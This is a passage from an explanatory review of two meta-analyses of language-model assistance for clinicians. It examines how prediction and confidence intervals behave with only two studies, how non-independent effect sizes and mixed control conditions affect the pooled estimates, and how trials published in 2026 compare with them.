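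For the composite scores, Wang and colleagues also give a prediction interval, from −31.65 to 41.42 points. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) explains that about 95% of true study effects should lie within such an interval. A confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average effect, so the prediction interval is more relevant to a hospital that differs from the ones studied. With hundreds of studies, the confidence interval could become very narrow while the prediction interval stayed wide, because more research does not reduce the differences between hospitals.

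The calculation is

Prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that is about 2 with many studies and larger with few.

The composite result almost certainly combines two studies, the American trials of diagnosis and management. Pooling their gains of 2 points (−4 to 8) and 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) by a standard method reproduces the average of 4.88 and its confidence interval exactly. The same calculation puts the variance between studies (τ²) at about 3.6 and the squared standard error of the average (SE²) at about 4.7. The square root of their sum is 2.9, which has to be multiplied by 12.7 to give a prediction interval as wide as the published one. With a multiplier of 2, the interval would run from about −1 to 11.

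The published prediction interval is wide almost entirely because of its multiplier, which is so large because two studies provide only one difference from which to estimate how much effects vary. The interval is therefore no reason to fear that a chatbot will lower a hospital's scores by 30 points. Statisticians disagree about whether an interval based on two studies is worth calculating. The formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* takes t from a distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies, so with two studies there are zero degrees of freedom and the formula cannot produce an interval. *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Anxiety, Depressive Symptoms and Psychological Distress*, a review that had at most two trials for each outcome, omits such intervals as uninterpretable.

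The confidence intervals have a related problem. The interval from 0.65 to 9.12 uses a multiplier of 1.96, as if the variation between studies were known exactly. The Hartung–Knapp method allows for uncertainty in that variation. With two studies its multiplier is 12.7, which would widen the interval to about −23 to 32. *Efficacy and Safety of Subcutaneous Rocatinlimab in Adults With Moderate‐to‐Severe Atopic Dermatitis*, a review of an eczema drug, explains that with two studies, the first method may give intervals that are too narrow and the second may give intervals that are far too wide.

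Wang and colleagues probably used the second method for accuracy, because the interval is so wide. The first method would have given an interval of about 1.0 to 2.5 for the risk ratio. If they did use the second, the choice of method explains more than the data do about why the gain in composite scores was significant and the gain in accuracy was not.

Two studies cannot represent medicine in general, however well they are pooled. Both American trials tested GPT-4 on doctors from the same three institutions. Adding the Pakistani trial, which found a gain of 27.5 points, would raise the average from 4.9 to about 12 points under the same standard method and widen the confidence interval to between −3 and 27.

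### Why the two reviews differ in certainty

The reviews give compatible estimates of the benefit, but they differ in how much evidence supports each average. On a test with a standard deviation of 16 points, a gain of 4.88 points is a g of about 0.3, and 0.20 is well within its interval (0.04 to 0.57).

Wang and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies in their main results and used three preprints to check whether those results held up. They also covered more kinds of work than Tretow and colleagues, including clinical documentation, where LLMs improved quality but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. They did not combine unlike outcomes, so each average included only two or three of their ten studies. Tretow and colleagues looked only at diagnostic accuracy and converted every result to g, so all 15 studies could contribute to one figure. This makes the figure more precise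 but harder to interpret, because it puts points on a reasoning rubric and correct diagnoses on the same scale.

Those 15 studies supplied 43 effect sizes, about three each, and results from the same study are not independent. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, for example, three groups received advice in different formats but shared one control group. If that control group happened to be weak, all three gains would look too large. If the analysis treated such results as independent, its interval of 0.12 to 0.29 would be too narrow. With three effect sizes per study and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would make the proper interval about 40% wider, or roughly 0.08 to 0.32, which still excludes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues accounted for this dependence by grouping effect sizes within experiments, so that the model estimated variation within experiments separately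 from variation between them.

Mixed control conditions make the pooled average harder to apply. Tretow and colleagues compared assisted physicians with physicians "without LLM support", which could mean doctors working from memory or doctors using a search engine. In the AMIE study, the gain was 18 points compared with no help but only 7 compared with search, so a hospital with good reference works can probably expect a smaller gain than the pooled average.

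Based on the reviews, language-model assistance probably produces a small average gain on diagnostic cases. The gain in any particular setting is much less certain, and neither average can show which clinicians or tasks account for the gain.

### Trials that came too late

Both searches ended in June 2025, too early to include several trials published in 2026, such as ALLIANCE, REFINe, the Marburg trial in students, the Madrid trial of simulated consultations and the clinic trial in Kenya. The trial of AI-first and AI-second advice by Everett and colleagues also appeared in a journal in 2026, but a preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, came out in June 2025, so a review that accepted preprints could have included it.

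Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives an approximate g. This puts the newer diagnostic trials on roughly the same scale as the pooled result. The figure for Pakistan assumes a standard deviation of 16 points.

| Trial | Effect of the LLM | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | Top-1 accuracy 33.3%, compared with 35.0% | −0.04 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Odds ratio 2.68, top-3 accuracy | 0.54 |
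| REFINe | Odds ratio 2.8, top-3 accuracy | 0.57 |
| Roemer and colleagues | Odds ratio 7.0, top-1 accuracy | 1.1 |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan | 27.5 rubric points | 1.7 |

All five fall outside the interval of 0.12 to 0.29. This does not contradict Tretow and colleagues, because their interval describes the average effect, not the range of effects. Four are larger than the pooled gain, so an updated average would probably be higher. But two of those four, REFINe and the Madrid trial, had control groups that worked from memory, and a third tested students. An updated review would have to separate these conditions before attributing any increase to better models.

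In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure, which converts to a g of 0.14 in favour of the LLM, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This is similar in size to the pooled gain of 0.20 in diagnostic accuracy, but a review should not average the two figures because they measure different outcomes.
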